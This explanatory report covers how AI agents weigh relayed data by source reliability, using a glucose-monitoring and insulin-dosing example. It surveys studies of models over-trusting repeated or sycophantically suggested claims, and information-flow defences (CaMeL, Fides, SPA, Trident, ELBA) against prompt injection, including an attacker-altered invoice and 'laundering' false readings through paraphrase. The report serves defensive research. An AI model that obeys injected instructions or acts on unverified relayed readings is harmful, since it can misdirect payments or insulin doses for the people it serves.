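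Fusion combines two opinions. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) uses a version called cumulative fusion:

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)
u = u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

Disbelief follows the same formula as belief. If a second, independent server leads the agent to the same opinion of (0.63, 0.035, 0.335), fusing the two opinions gives (0.757, 0.042, 0.201), or a probability of 78%.

A copied report would also raise the answer to 78%, so subjective logic alone doesn't prevent double counting. *PaTAS* (2025) notes that the right form of fusion depends on whether the sources are correlated. Averaging fusion, one alternative, leaves two identical opinions at 66%.

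If two sensors report through one server, the agent should fuse their reports first and then discount the result once for the server, which gives 68%. Discounting each report before fusing them gives 78%, because it treats the server's reliability as independent for each report.

Researchers disagree about the discounting rule. *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (2013) discusses a simple alternative under which an agent completely disbelieves a claim whenever a source is certain the claim is false, however little the agent trusts that source. The paper describes this as questionable, since discounting should generally increase uncertainty. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) proposes a revision that ties opinions more closely to the amount of evidence. Two programs that use "subjective logic" could therefore produce different numbers from the same records.

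### Why calculated trust can mislead

Trust doesn't always carry over from one party to the next. A user may have good reason to trust the maintainers of pydexcom to write working code, but that is little reason to trust their judgment of other people's tool servers. Discounting a report at each step of a chain makes sense only if each party is a good judge of the next, or at least checks what it receives.

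The error rate of relayed readings is also hard to estimate. If eight fingersticks in a row agree with the relayed readings, the error rate could still be as high as 31% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 5% would take 59 comparisons without an error. Few users will do that many, and a server update could make the earlier comparisons irrelevant.

The most serious objection is that attackers don't make mistakes at random. For example, a system that rated sources by counting their past successes would have given the postmark-mcp email server its highest rating just before the server turned malicious.

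The chain model can allow for this in a crude way. If a single relay with a random flip rate of 5% also has a 5% chance of being hostile and always reporting "high", one "high" report gives a probability of 52% instead of 68%. Two separate measurements that both arrive as "high" give 66% instead of 98%, and further reports through the same relay can't raise the probability any higher. A fingerstick could raise it because the relay has no control over that reading.

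### The weakest-link rule

A simpler approach is to trust a value only as much as the least trusted relay that could have changed it. The agent can use ranks such as "official", "known" and "unknown" instead of probabilities. A reading that passed through Dexcom's cloud, pydexcom and an unknown server would rank as unknown.

This rule overstates reliability when errors are random. Four relays that are each 95% reliable would together be rated 95%, although their final report is right only 83% of the time. The rule suits attacks better, because one hostile relay can replace the reading no matter how careful the others are. Repeating a report through the same unknown server doesn't raise its rank.

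The drawback of the weakest-link rule is that most data from community servers would rank lowest, even if it had been accurate for years. If the reading carries a valid signature from the sensor, the agent can leave the relays out of the comparison, though it still has to check the reading's age. The agent can also combine the rule with the probability calculation, using probability to estimate the user's glucose and the weakest link to limit what it does with the estimate.

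### Do models favour reliable sources?

A language model normally reads the reports and produces an answer without doing any of these calculations explicitly. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested how 13 models weigh conflicting reports in 500 invented scenarios. In one test, two sources disagreed about a fact. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two records and measured how far each model's choices shifted with them. In separate requests, they asked the models which source had the better record.

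They also tested independence by comparing two reports based on one observation with two reports based on separate observations. The table gives results for five of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

| Model | Identified the source with the better record | Shift in choices when the records were swapped | Shift when the second report had a separate origin |
|---|---|---|---|
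| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 42 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 35 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 27 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 75 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 20 points |

When two reports differ only in their sources' track records, an agent should prefer the one from the source with the better record, so GPT-6 Sol's result is close to ideal. GPT-5.4 could identify the better source every time, but this hardly affected its choices. It responded much more to whether reports had separate origins. An agent's ability to say which server is more reliable is therefore poor evidence that it will rely on that server.

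The order of the reports also affected some models. Changing which report came first shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points, while swapping the sources' records shifted them by less than 1. The order made almost no difference to GPT-6 Sol's choices.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on exam questions they could answer correctly, adding a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when its source was described as more accurate, with stated accuracy rates ranging from 20% to 90%. Results from a lookup tool were especially persuasive. For most models, a user's statement that the tool had returned the answer was nearly as persuasive as a real tool result.

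This is a concern for relayed data because an unofficial server's output reaches the agent as a tool result. Making a model more resistant to suggestions is not a good solution. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the same suggestions came from an apparently reliable source, Opus 5 adopted only 27% and Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. Prompts that told models to resist the user also made them less likely to accept good corrections from other sources.

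Models also respond to the type of source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and things. The models generally favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. This ranking is a sensible default for many public facts, but it would be a poor guide to a glucose reading, where the user's fingerstick may be better evidence than an official app that has frozen.

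Agents can choose a worse option because it comes from a source they prefer. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 agent models on choosing products, hotels and papers, where the worse option met one fewer of the user's requirements than the better one. When the worse option came from a site the model preferred and the better one from a site it tended to avoid, the agents chose the worse option about two-thirds of the time. When the sites were swapped, they almost never did.

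### Repetition and wording

Repetition can overturn these preferences. Schuster and colleagues set a claim from one government source against a social media claim that appeared twice. All 13 models favoured the social media claim, even when both copies came from the same account. When the researchers showed that claim only once but listed two accounts as its sources, the models still preferred the government's claim, so the repeated text evidently mattered more than the number of sources.

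Metales and colleagues measured a similar effect with false claims about invented people. They showed each model one or three news reports and asked whether the claim was true. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
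| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The models had no other information about these people and accepted true claims about as often as false ones, so the results measure how they respond to copying rather than how well they detect lies. Different outlet names added to the effect. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less affected by exact copies but accepted every claim after three reworded reports, although new wording doesn't show that anyone checked the facts again.

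These four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones can do better. Shao and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna on 2,976 small problems with an exact answer. Each problem had two sources that gave three reports each, and each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on one another, from fully independent to perfect copies.

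Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the reports almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Haiku 5.5 gave three perfect copies the weight of 2.9 independent reports when the right weight was 1. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight and stayed close to the prior. The strongest models can therefore do the calculation when they know how much the reports depend on each other, but agents rarely get exact figures for this.

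A model may recognize that reports overlap and still fail to discount them. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 medical publications, some of which came from the same clinical trial. For three sets of publications, the model correctly identified the independent study in all ten attempts on each set. But when it had to weigh the evidence, it gave too much credit to a second publication from the same trial in all five attempts on each set.

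The layout of a reply can have a similar effect. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested six public models and found that splitting the same content into more records shifted their decisions by 10 to 33 percentage points. Wrongly merging separate records shifted decisions the other way by 9 to 32 points. A glucose server that returned one reading under "latest", "current" and "history" might therefore make that reading look better supported than it is.

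### Do labels and instructions help?

Labels can help, but the effect depends on the model. In the table above, the note about a shared source stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from accepting any of the claims and made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4. A provenance table that listed the same wire story as the source of each copy reduced acceptance to 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but left phi4 at 88%.

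Telling a model how to use information about its sources can greatly change how it weighs them. When Zhang and colleagues restated the facts about each source to Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of swapping the sources' records rose from 1 to 26 points. Adding a rule for weighing the evidence raised it to 64. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B still ignored the records. Krishna and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on two further sets of publications, and it gave extra credit to repeated trials in four of five attempts per set. It stopped doing this when they told it to group publications by study.

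The popular instruction to "count each source once" can make models less accurate. Shao and colleagues told models to use only the earliest report from each source. This made Haiku 5.5 more accurate when the three reports were perfect copies. When the reports were independent, it made Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol discard good evidence, and their typical error rose from almost zero to about 21 percentage points. Three readings from one sensor over 15 minutes are separate measurements, so an agent that kept only the earliest would lose the trend and the most recent value.

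Training may be more reliable than instructions, at least for small models. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini on reports with a stated history, rewarding them for keeping their answer when a report was only relayed and for changing it when a new observation arrived. After eight relays that added no evidence, ordinary training left the models' odds off by a factor of about three. The new method cut this drift, measured on a logarithmic scale, by 89% to 91%, and the models still responded to new evidence. But Huang and colleagues supplied the history of every report, which an unofficial relay may not do.

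Source labels can also mislead. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight models give a statement, even if the claim is unauthenticated. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models treat a brand's name and its web address alike if they look similar. A community server with "dexcom" in its name might benefit from this even if nobody meant to deceive. The agent's own software, not the server, should therefore assign the label.

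Lowering a model's trust in a source may not change what the model does. *Beyond Belief* (2026) found that models may act on information they explicitly distrust. Warnings can also reduce trust in genuine information. For Gemma-2-27B, even an unrelated message reduced the credibility of genuine items more than that of false ones.

### Retrieval systems that weight sources

Some systems score sources before the model reads them, so the model has less to judge itself. An early example, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024), gets a separate answer from each source, then takes a vote that gives reliable sources more weight.

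*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a simpler method that multiplies each page's relevance to the question by a reliability score for its source. In the cereal bar example, a scraper's copy with a relevance of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.5 would score 0.45. The manufacturer's page, with a relevance of 0.7 and a reliability of 0.9, would score 0.63 and rank higher. The method can still rank an outdated page first if the site as a whole has a high reliability score.

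Accurate reliability scores for sources matter more than the formula used to combine their statements. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) compared ways for an agent's memory to handle contradictory statements. With accurate scores, Bayesian updating predicted the current value correctly every time, compared with 74.3% of the time for keeping the latest statement. When every source had the same score, Bayesian updating was correct 67.1% of the time, compared with 73.5% for keeping the latest statement. The test was synthetic and didn't use a language model, so the 100% accuracy is an upper limit.

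Accurate credibility scores are hard to obtain. *CrEst* (2025) estimates a document's credibility from its agreement with the other documents retrieved, which fails if most of them are unreliable or copy the same mistake. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) used published ratings of news outlets, and acknowledges that these can be biased and that its method treats an outlet as equally credible on every topic and at all times. *ReliableRAG* (2026) was tested with three false documents per question, using either scores estimated by a model or scores assigned by the researchers, who gave every genuine document 10 and every false one 1. An agent in ordinary use would never have scores as good as the ones the researchers assigned.

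Removing copied reports before a model reads the evidence doesn't require judging which sources are reliable. Metales and colleagues tried this on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted claims. Showing phi4 only one report from each detected group of copies reduced the share of copied lies it accepted from at least 57% to 9%. When the copies were reworded and contained invented details, the share was still 34% after filtering. The filter also reduced the share of true claims phi4 accepted by 2.4 percentage points.

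A glucose tool server could do something similar. If the same reading arrived through both Share and a phone notification, the server could return it once, list both routes, and add that seven of the last eight readings had matched a fingerstick. Ordinary code could then combine the evidence, and the model would only have to explain the result.

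## Tracking source labels inside the agent

A glucose server can list every route a reading took, but the list is of little use if the agent's model drops it when rewriting the reply. Information-flow control avoids this by keeping a label on each value while the agent copies it, combines it with other values and acts on it. Ordinary software assigns and checks the labels, so the model can't drop or change them. Computer scientists developed the method in the 1970s, and researchers have recently adapted it to agents, mainly to stop prompt injection.

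### How integrity labels work

An integrity label shows which sources could have influenced a value. The simplest version has two levels, trusted and untrusted. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe an agent system whose rules are typical:

- Every value starts with the label of its source. The user's question is trusted, and a reply from a web page or a community server is untrusted.
- A result takes the lowest label among its inputs, as under the weakest-link rule.
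- Each tool has a minimum level for its inputs, and the system refuses any call that falls below it.

If I(x) is the integrity level of a value x, the middle rule is

I(result) = min(I(input 1), I(input 2), ..., I(input n))

Many systems add a second label for confidentiality, under which a result is as secret as its most secret input.

Suppose an agent can send doses to an insulin pump, and the pump tool accepts only trusted inputs. The running example would go like this:

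| Step | Value | Depends on | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks about a correction dose | The question | The user | Trusted |
| The agent loads the user's settings | Target 100 mg/dL, sensitivity 50 mg/dL per unit | The user | Trusted |
| The community server replies | 200 mg/dL | The server | Untrusted |
| A model summarises the reply | "Glucose is high and steady" | The reply | Untrusted |
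| The agent calculates a dose | 2 units | The settings and the reply | Untrusted |
| The agent proposes to send the dose to the pump | 2 units | The calculation | Untrusted, so the system refuses |

The summary contains neither the number nor the server's name, but it is still untrusted because it came from an untrusted reply. Without this rule, an attacker could get a false reading past the pump's check by having a model reword it. Girrens and Wang call this "laundering".

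Labels also have to cover decisions. Suppose the agent plans to text the user's partner "Please call me" if glucose is above 180. The wording is fixed and trusted, but a false reading of 200 would still cause the agent to send the message. SPA therefore applies the reading's label to every step that depends on this condition, so it treats the message as untrusted.

### CaMeL and Fides

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, divides an agent's work between two models. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, a planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in restricted Python. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text when the program calls it. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its sources and with who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the arguments and their tags, then allows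 or denies the call.

A hidden instruction in the glucose reply could not change the program, because the planning model never reads the reply, but a false reading could still get through. A policy could block dose calculations that use a number from a community server, but someone has to write that policy. Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's tags can express more than a simple ranking, but they depend on each tool's policy being correct and complete. The developer Simon Willison, who has followed prompt injection for years, wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" before CaMeL.

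*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, which lets the planning model choose its next step after each tool reply and tracks labels while the agent runs. Once the planner has read an untrusted reply, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted. To delay this, Fides can store a reply in a variable that the planner can't read. The planner can then send an isolated model a narrow question about the reply, such as whether the reading is above 180. Microsoft (2026) has added Fides to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature.

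### Checking the whole plan first

SPA checks a plan before running any of it. A model writes the complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step, and a checker follows the labels through every step and both branches of every "if". If any step breaks a rule, SPA rejects the plan and doesn't let the model revise it, since repeated attempts could help an attacker find a plan that passes.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with gpt-5.4-nano on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark with 97 tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. In the benchmark, attackers hide instructions in tool results. None of the 949 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 29.0% of ordinary tasks with label checks, down from 53.0% without them.

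Only four attacks succeeded without the label checks, because SPA's planner never sees tool results. Adding the checks stopped those four but lowered task completion by 24 percentage points. The checks might have helped more in a test where attackers falsified the values themselves. About 53% of the runs with label checks ended when the checker refused a plan, typically because the plan passed an untrusted tool result to a tool that required trusted input. A plan to calculate a dose from a community server's reading would fail for the same reason, even if the reading was right.

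### Trident and the caterer's invoice

*Trident* (2026) describes a system that can accept some untrusted values. In its main example, a user asks an agent to deal with a caterer's email containing an invoice. An attacker has added a line claiming that the caterer's bank details have changed. The agent can't plan the payment in advance, because only the email shows which caterer to pay and how much.

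Trident applies a different rule to each part of the payment. The account number must come from the company's own record of the vendor, which is trusted, so the attacker's account fails the check. No trusted record contains the amount, so Trident accepts the untrusted amount from the email if it is no more than $5,000. SPA couldn't do this, because it sets one minimum level for all the inputs to a tool.

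The cap limits the loss, but a false bill for $4,900 from a real vendor would still pass. A glucose agent that accepted untrusted readings for doses of up to 1 unit would have the same weakness. A false reading of 200 would lead to a proposed dose of 2 units, which the system would refuse, but a false reading of 140 would lead to a dose of 0.8 units, which it would allow.

To decide what to do next, Trident's planning model needs to learn something about the email. It can ask a separate model questions that have a fixed set of answers, and the system counts how much information each answer could carry. Whether the email contains an invoice costs 1 bit. Which of three vendors sent it costs log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The administrator sets a limit β on these answers and a limit σ on feedback such as failed calls. For fixed trusted inputs, user decisions and model randomness, an attacker can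 then steer the agent into at most

2^(β + σ)

different sequences of observable steps. The researchers proved this and checked the proof in Lean.

The limit is loose in practice. The median run on the researchers' own benchmark used at least 19 bits for answers and 5 for feedback, which allows about 17 million sequences. *Trident* reports that the limits did not contribute to its main results, which came from hiding the text, enforcing the rules and asking the user to review some actions.

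### Rules built into a programming language

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes ELBA, a system that enforces labels through a programming language. The model writes programs in Haskell, where a program's type shows what it is allowed to do. The compiler rejects a program with the wrong type before it runs.

In one case study, an agent compiles a bibliography and may use only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that writes to the file accepts only values of a type called Trusted, and only the function that downloads from DBLP can create them. In 100 tasks, the agent produced 925 citations, and none had a wrong author, year or identifier. An ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 wrong. A developer could protect a dosing tool similarly by making it accept only values of a "fingerstick" type, which only the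 meter's software can create. The agent could not then submit a Share reading as a fingerstick result.

ELBA uses LIO, an existing Haskell library, for information-flow control. When a program reads untrusted data, LIO lowers the program's label, and later calls that need more trust fail. An agent can pass untrusted data to a subagent without lowering its own label, as long as the agent doesn't read the result. The subagent can still use any tools its lower label permits, whereas CaMeL gives no tools to the model that reads untrusted text.

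Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, using four models from Opus 4.7 to Sonnet 5. With each system's rules switched on and no attack, ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. ELBA took about three times as long because it calls the model again as new data arrives.

The models resisted all of the benchmark's attacks even without the rules, so the researchers simulated a worse case by forcing subagents to follow the injected instructions. With the rules on, ELBA stopped all 735 attacks for each model and completed 294 to 351 of the 735 tasks. Without the rules, ELBA stopped 425 to 621 attacks and completed 494 to 558 tasks. The rules worked even when subagents followed the injected instructions, but they also blocked much legitimate work.

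### Attacks stopped, tasks completed and cost

*Trident* includes the most direct comparison of the other designs. It tests each system on AgentDojo and on ReplanInject, its own benchmark of 45 tasks, nearly all of which leave part of the plan to untrusted content. The tests deliberately use older models because the newest ones resist the attacks in these benchmarks without any defence. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1, assuming the user approves every request from systems that ask for approval.

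| System | AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | AgentDojo: successful attacks | AgentDojo: cost per run | ReplanInject: tasks completed under attack | ReplanInject: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.9% | 34.1% | $0.012 | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 46.4% | 0.0% | $0.034 | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| Fides | 26.8% | 0.1% | $0.025 | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| Fides with approvals | 46.0% | 3.1% | $0.026 | 36.6% | 6.5% |
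| Trident | 64.0% | 0.1% | $0.119 | 54.2% | 4.1% |

Trident completed the most tasks but cost about ten times as much as an undefended agent. Its lead depends on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Fides with approvals completed 75.2% of the ReplanInject tasks under attack, while Trident completed 64.4%. If the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, no ReplanInject attack succeeded against either system.

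CaMeL's failures on ReplanInject are the most relevant to relayed data. With GPT-4.1, it completed the task in only 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, it denied a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. A user who can get current readings only through a community server would often have harmless calls denied for the same reason.

### How labels get lost

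These systems can keep labels attached as long as every value moves through their own software. Many agents instead mix tool replies, notes and reasoning in one stream of text, and a later tool call may have no visible link to its source. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe three ways this happens, each of which could affect a glucose agent:

- The model paraphrases. "200 mg/dL" becomes "running high", and a search for the original text finds nothing.
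- The data influences a choice without appearing in it. After a false low reading, the agent orders orange juice, and the order doesn't mention glucose.
- Memory carries the data into a later session. The agent saves "often high at breakfast" on Monday and suggests a larger breakfast dose on Thursday.

Their tool, NeuroTaint, tries to reconstruct the links from the log of a finished run. It first records which sources fed into each step and stores this record alongside the agent's memory so that a later session can recover it. For each sensitive tool call, it then looks for traces of the source: a unique code it had added to the source text, shared wording, similar meaning, or a passage that resembles one part of a long page. If it finds none, it prompts a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the call if the source's content had been neutral.

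Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios built on 20 agent frameworks, in half of which untrusted data was meant to reach or influence a sensitive call. It found 187 of those 200 and raised 16 false alarms. Fides, given the same list of sources and sensitive tools, found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. On a combined measure of accuracy, F1, which has a maximum of 1, NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and Fides 0.522. The difference was small for repeated paraphrasing and largest for memory:

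| How the data reached the tool call | NeuroTaint | Fides |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased several times | 35 of 42 | 31 of 42 |
| Influenced a choice without appearing in it | 37 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Passed through memory or another agent | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Fides because its designers built it to block risky calls, not to explain them afterwards. Forty of its 92 misses came from four frameworks in which it flagged nothing, possibly because of how the researchers connected it. The researchers also built the benchmark themselves.

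NeuroTaint works only after the agent has acted, so it could help explain an overdose but not prevent one. It may also be weaker on numbers than on text. A dose of "2 units" shares no wording with a reading of "200 mg/dL", and the added code would be lost in the calculation. NeuroTaint would then depend on the language model's guess about what the agent would otherwise have done. For a dose, software could instead repeat the calculation with a different reading and check whether the dose changes.

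SPA handles memory more reliably by saving each result with its label. A later planner sees only a description, such as "glucose reading from Monday's question". If the plan uses the stored value, the original label comes back with it. To test this, Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's tasks across several questions. With label checks on, SPA retrieved a saved result 89.9% of the time when a later step needed it. The benchmark counted 0.2% of attacks as successful, or about two runs. The researchers note that it counted two runs as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan.

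### When everything becomes untrusted

Cautious labelling can instead mark too much data as untrusted. A result takes the least trusted label among its inputs and nothing raises it again, so untrusted labels spread as the agent works. Researchers call this label creep. Reading one recipe page could make the rest of a conversation untrusted, including answers based only on the user's own settings.

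Agents are especially prone to this problem. In an ordinary program, the effect of an "if" statement stops where its block of code ends. An agent that plans again after every reply has no end point like this, so each decision may depend on everything it has read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a position paper discussed further below, adds that nobody can yet reliably determine which parts of a model's input affected its output. It is therefore safest to assume that every part did.

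Labelling smaller pieces of data keeps more of it usable, but makes labelling mistakes possible. *AgentKernel* (2026) compares giving a whole session one label with labelling each item in the agent's memory. The session label never misses an untrusted influence, but a single web excerpt makes most of the memory unusable. With separate labels, the user's settings stay usable after the agent reads a recipe page. However, these labels are reliable only if the software correctly identifies each item's sources, and an attacker can write text that makes those sources harder to identify.

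Developers can also divide the work among several agents. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this without a language model. Five agents shared tasks of 20 tool calls, some of which introduced a restrictive label. The simulation used secrecy labels, but labels marking data as untrusted would spread the same way.

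The label spread least when agents that needed each other's data communicated directly. When four of the 20 calls introduced the label, sending everything through a central coordinator increased the share of affected calls by about 5 percentage points. Adding agents reduced the spread but created more links to monitor. Connecting every pair takes 10 links for five agents and 190 for 20. Giving all the sensitive tools to the same few agents also reduced the spread, so a developer might have one agent handle everything from the community glucose server. No arrangement stopped the spread completely, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a controlled way to relax labels.

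### Careful and careless relays get the same label

An integrity label shows who could have influenced a value, not whether the value is accurate. If there are only two levels, readings from *nightscout-mcp*, which gives the age of each reading, get the same untrusted label as readings from the T1D Manager relay code, which drops the date and time zone. If the developer trusted Dexcom's official app, a reading from a frozen copy of that app would be labeled trusted.

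Someone has to choose these labels in advance. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), research systems most often leave the choice to the developer or administrator who sets up the agent. That label stays the same even if the server's code or owner later changes. *Trident* acknowledges that its system doesn't check whether content is true, so a false answer in the right format still reaches the planner.

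Most of these systems also protect tool calls and not the agent's opinions. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, give the example of an agent that reviews scientific papers. If a paper includes the claim that leading experts consider it the best in its field, the agent may rate it too highly without making any forbidden call. They propose a requirement called judgment integrity:

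J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here J is the agent's decision, q the user's request, d the data, and δ an addition that should make no difference to a correct answer. In their assessment, CaMeL fully protects against injected instructions and forbidden data flows but doesn't protect the agent's judgment, and it assumes that the tools can be trusted. Even an agent whose decision was unaffected by δ could be misled by a false reading of 200, because a reading of 200 should lead to a different answer than one of 120.

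This gap matters when a user only asks whether they need a correction dose, because the agent may never call a pump tool and the user may inject whatever the answer recommends. SPA covers this case by treating the screen as another destination with a minimum integrity level and blanking out anything below it. But the glucose reading and the dose calculated from it have the same integrity label, so a rule that hid an untrusted dose would hide the reading too.

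### Graded labels

*Causality Laundering* (2026) allows finer distinctions by ranking five kinds of source, from least to most trusted: tool descriptions, untrusted tool results, trusted tool results, the user's input and the operator's instructions. A signed API response counts as a trusted result and raw text from a web page as an untrusted one. A value derived from several sources still takes the lowest level among them. If an agent calculated a dose from a signed glucose reading and a scraped carbohydrate figure, the dose would count as untrusted, like the carbohydrate figure.

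*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses three levels called untrusted, validated and trusted. A value becomes validated once it passes a format check, and the output of a deterministic tool is trusted. This scheme would work less well for a relay than for a calculator, because a forged value can pass the format check, and a server that always copies the wrong field is deterministic, so its output would be trusted. *SoK* (2025) instead proposes numerical scores and reserves high ones for local functions, signed software and authenticated first-party services.

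Labels could also show how much each source contributed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests measuring this by removing or changing an input and observing how the agent's actions change. In the dosing example, changing the reading from 200 to 120 lowers the dose from 2 units to 0.4, while replacing a recipe page the agent also read changes nothing. By this measure, the dose depends heavily on the glucose server and not at all on the recipe. The paper presents this as a research direction. The method could be difficult to apply to text, where a source may matter only in combination with others.

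None of these schemes measures accuracy directly. A developer could base a relay's level on how well its past readings have matched fingerstick tests, but would have to keep updating that comparison.

### Endorsement

Endorsement is a deliberate decision to treat a value from an untrusted source as trusted for one stated purpose. It lets a system use an honest relay's data without trusting everything the relay sends. For example, if a fingerstick confirms the reading of 200, the user could endorse that reading for a dose calculation.

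The permission should be narrow. In *PerMIT* (2026), a system for protecting an agent's long-term memory, each endorsement covers one exact value and one tool. The user's approval of 200 for the dose calculator would not cover a reading of 205, or the use of 200 by a tool that changes pump settings. PerMIT deliberately does not restrict when endorsed values are used or how separately endorsed values are combined. A glucose agent would also need an expiry time, because a reading of 200 that was right at breakfast could cause an overdose at lunch.

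Users would soon tire of endorsing every reading, and people who see too many requests tend to approve them without looking. If the sensor signed its readings, software could handle some of these requests by checking the signature, the sensor's identity and the age of the reading, then endorsing the value for the dose calculator. The community server could deliver the reading without being trusted.

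*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports treating a signature as one reason to relax a label, within limits that a policy sets. It warns that authentication doesn't show that data is correct. A policy might therefore endorse a glucose reading for display based on its signature alone, but require a matching fingerstick before endorsing it for a dose.

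## Limiting actions by source and reporting trust to the user

AndroidAPS (AAPS), the open-source insulin app, already limits how it uses a glucose reading according to the reading's source. It accepts readings from many sensors and relays, but it allows its fastest form of automatic dosing at all times only with trusted sources. It still uses readings from other sources, with tighter limits on the doses they can trigger.

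### How AAPS treats each source

The restricted doses are called super micro boluses, or SMBs. In an example from AndroidAPS's *Key AAPS features*, an older algorithm would add 1 unit by raising the pump's background rate, while SMBs might deliver 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 units at five-minute intervals. This lowers high glucose faster, but a false high reading can also do harm faster.

Users choose when AAPS may give SMBs. Two settings, "always" and "after carbs" (the six hours after a recorded meal), are available only if AAPS detects a reliable glucose source. Without one, users can still allow SMBs while they are absorbing carbohydrates or when they have set a low temporary target, and AAPS can still adjust the background rate.

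According to AndroidAPS's *Compatible CGMs*, a trusted source is a sensor that regulators have approved for use in commercial automated insulin systems. The app that relays its readings must also be able to tell AAPS which sensor they came from. A table pairs each sensor with the apps that qualify. For the Dexcom G7, that table and AndroidAPS's *Dexcom G7, ONE+ and Stelo* together give these results:

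| Route of a Dexcom G7 reading | SMBs at all times? |
|---|---|
| xDrip connects directly to the sensor | Yes |
| Juggluco, another Android app, connects to the sensor and broadcasts straight to AAPS | Yes |
| A patched copy of Dexcom's app sends the reading to AAPS | Yes |
| AAPS reads it from the official app's notification | Yes |
| xDrip reads it from the official app's notification | No |
| xDrip follows a cloud account | No |

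If Dexcom's app displays 200 in a notification, AAPS trusts the number when it reads the notification itself, but not when xDrip reads it and passes the number on. This is probably because AAPS reads notifications only from supported glucose apps. xDrip's *Companion App Mode* warns that if two apps show glucose notifications, xDrip can't tell them apart. If the user's phone also displayed their brother's glucose, xDrip could pass on the brother's reading.

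AAPS's notification reader, the trusted route, gets no trend arrow, can't recover missed readings, ignores "LOW" and "HIGH", and stamps each value with the time the notification appeared. On some phones, xDrip can listen to the G7's Bluetooth signal while the official app stays in control. This gives xDrip the exact time and trend of each reading and fills gaps. AAPS lists no exception for this set-up, so it apparently still treats the data as untrusted. The rule seems to depend more on how well AAPS can identify the source than on how complete the data is.

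### How the rule has changed

Before the rule took its current form, the developer scottleibrand warned users of do-it-yourself receivers such as xDrip, in a proposed change to the OpenAPS code, not to allow SMBs at all times. A sensor could produce a long series of false high readings that didn't fall as the user's glucose fell, which created a small risk of serious hypoglycaemia. Dexcom's official apps replaced such readings with question marks when the signal was noisy, but the do-it-yourself receivers did not yet do this.

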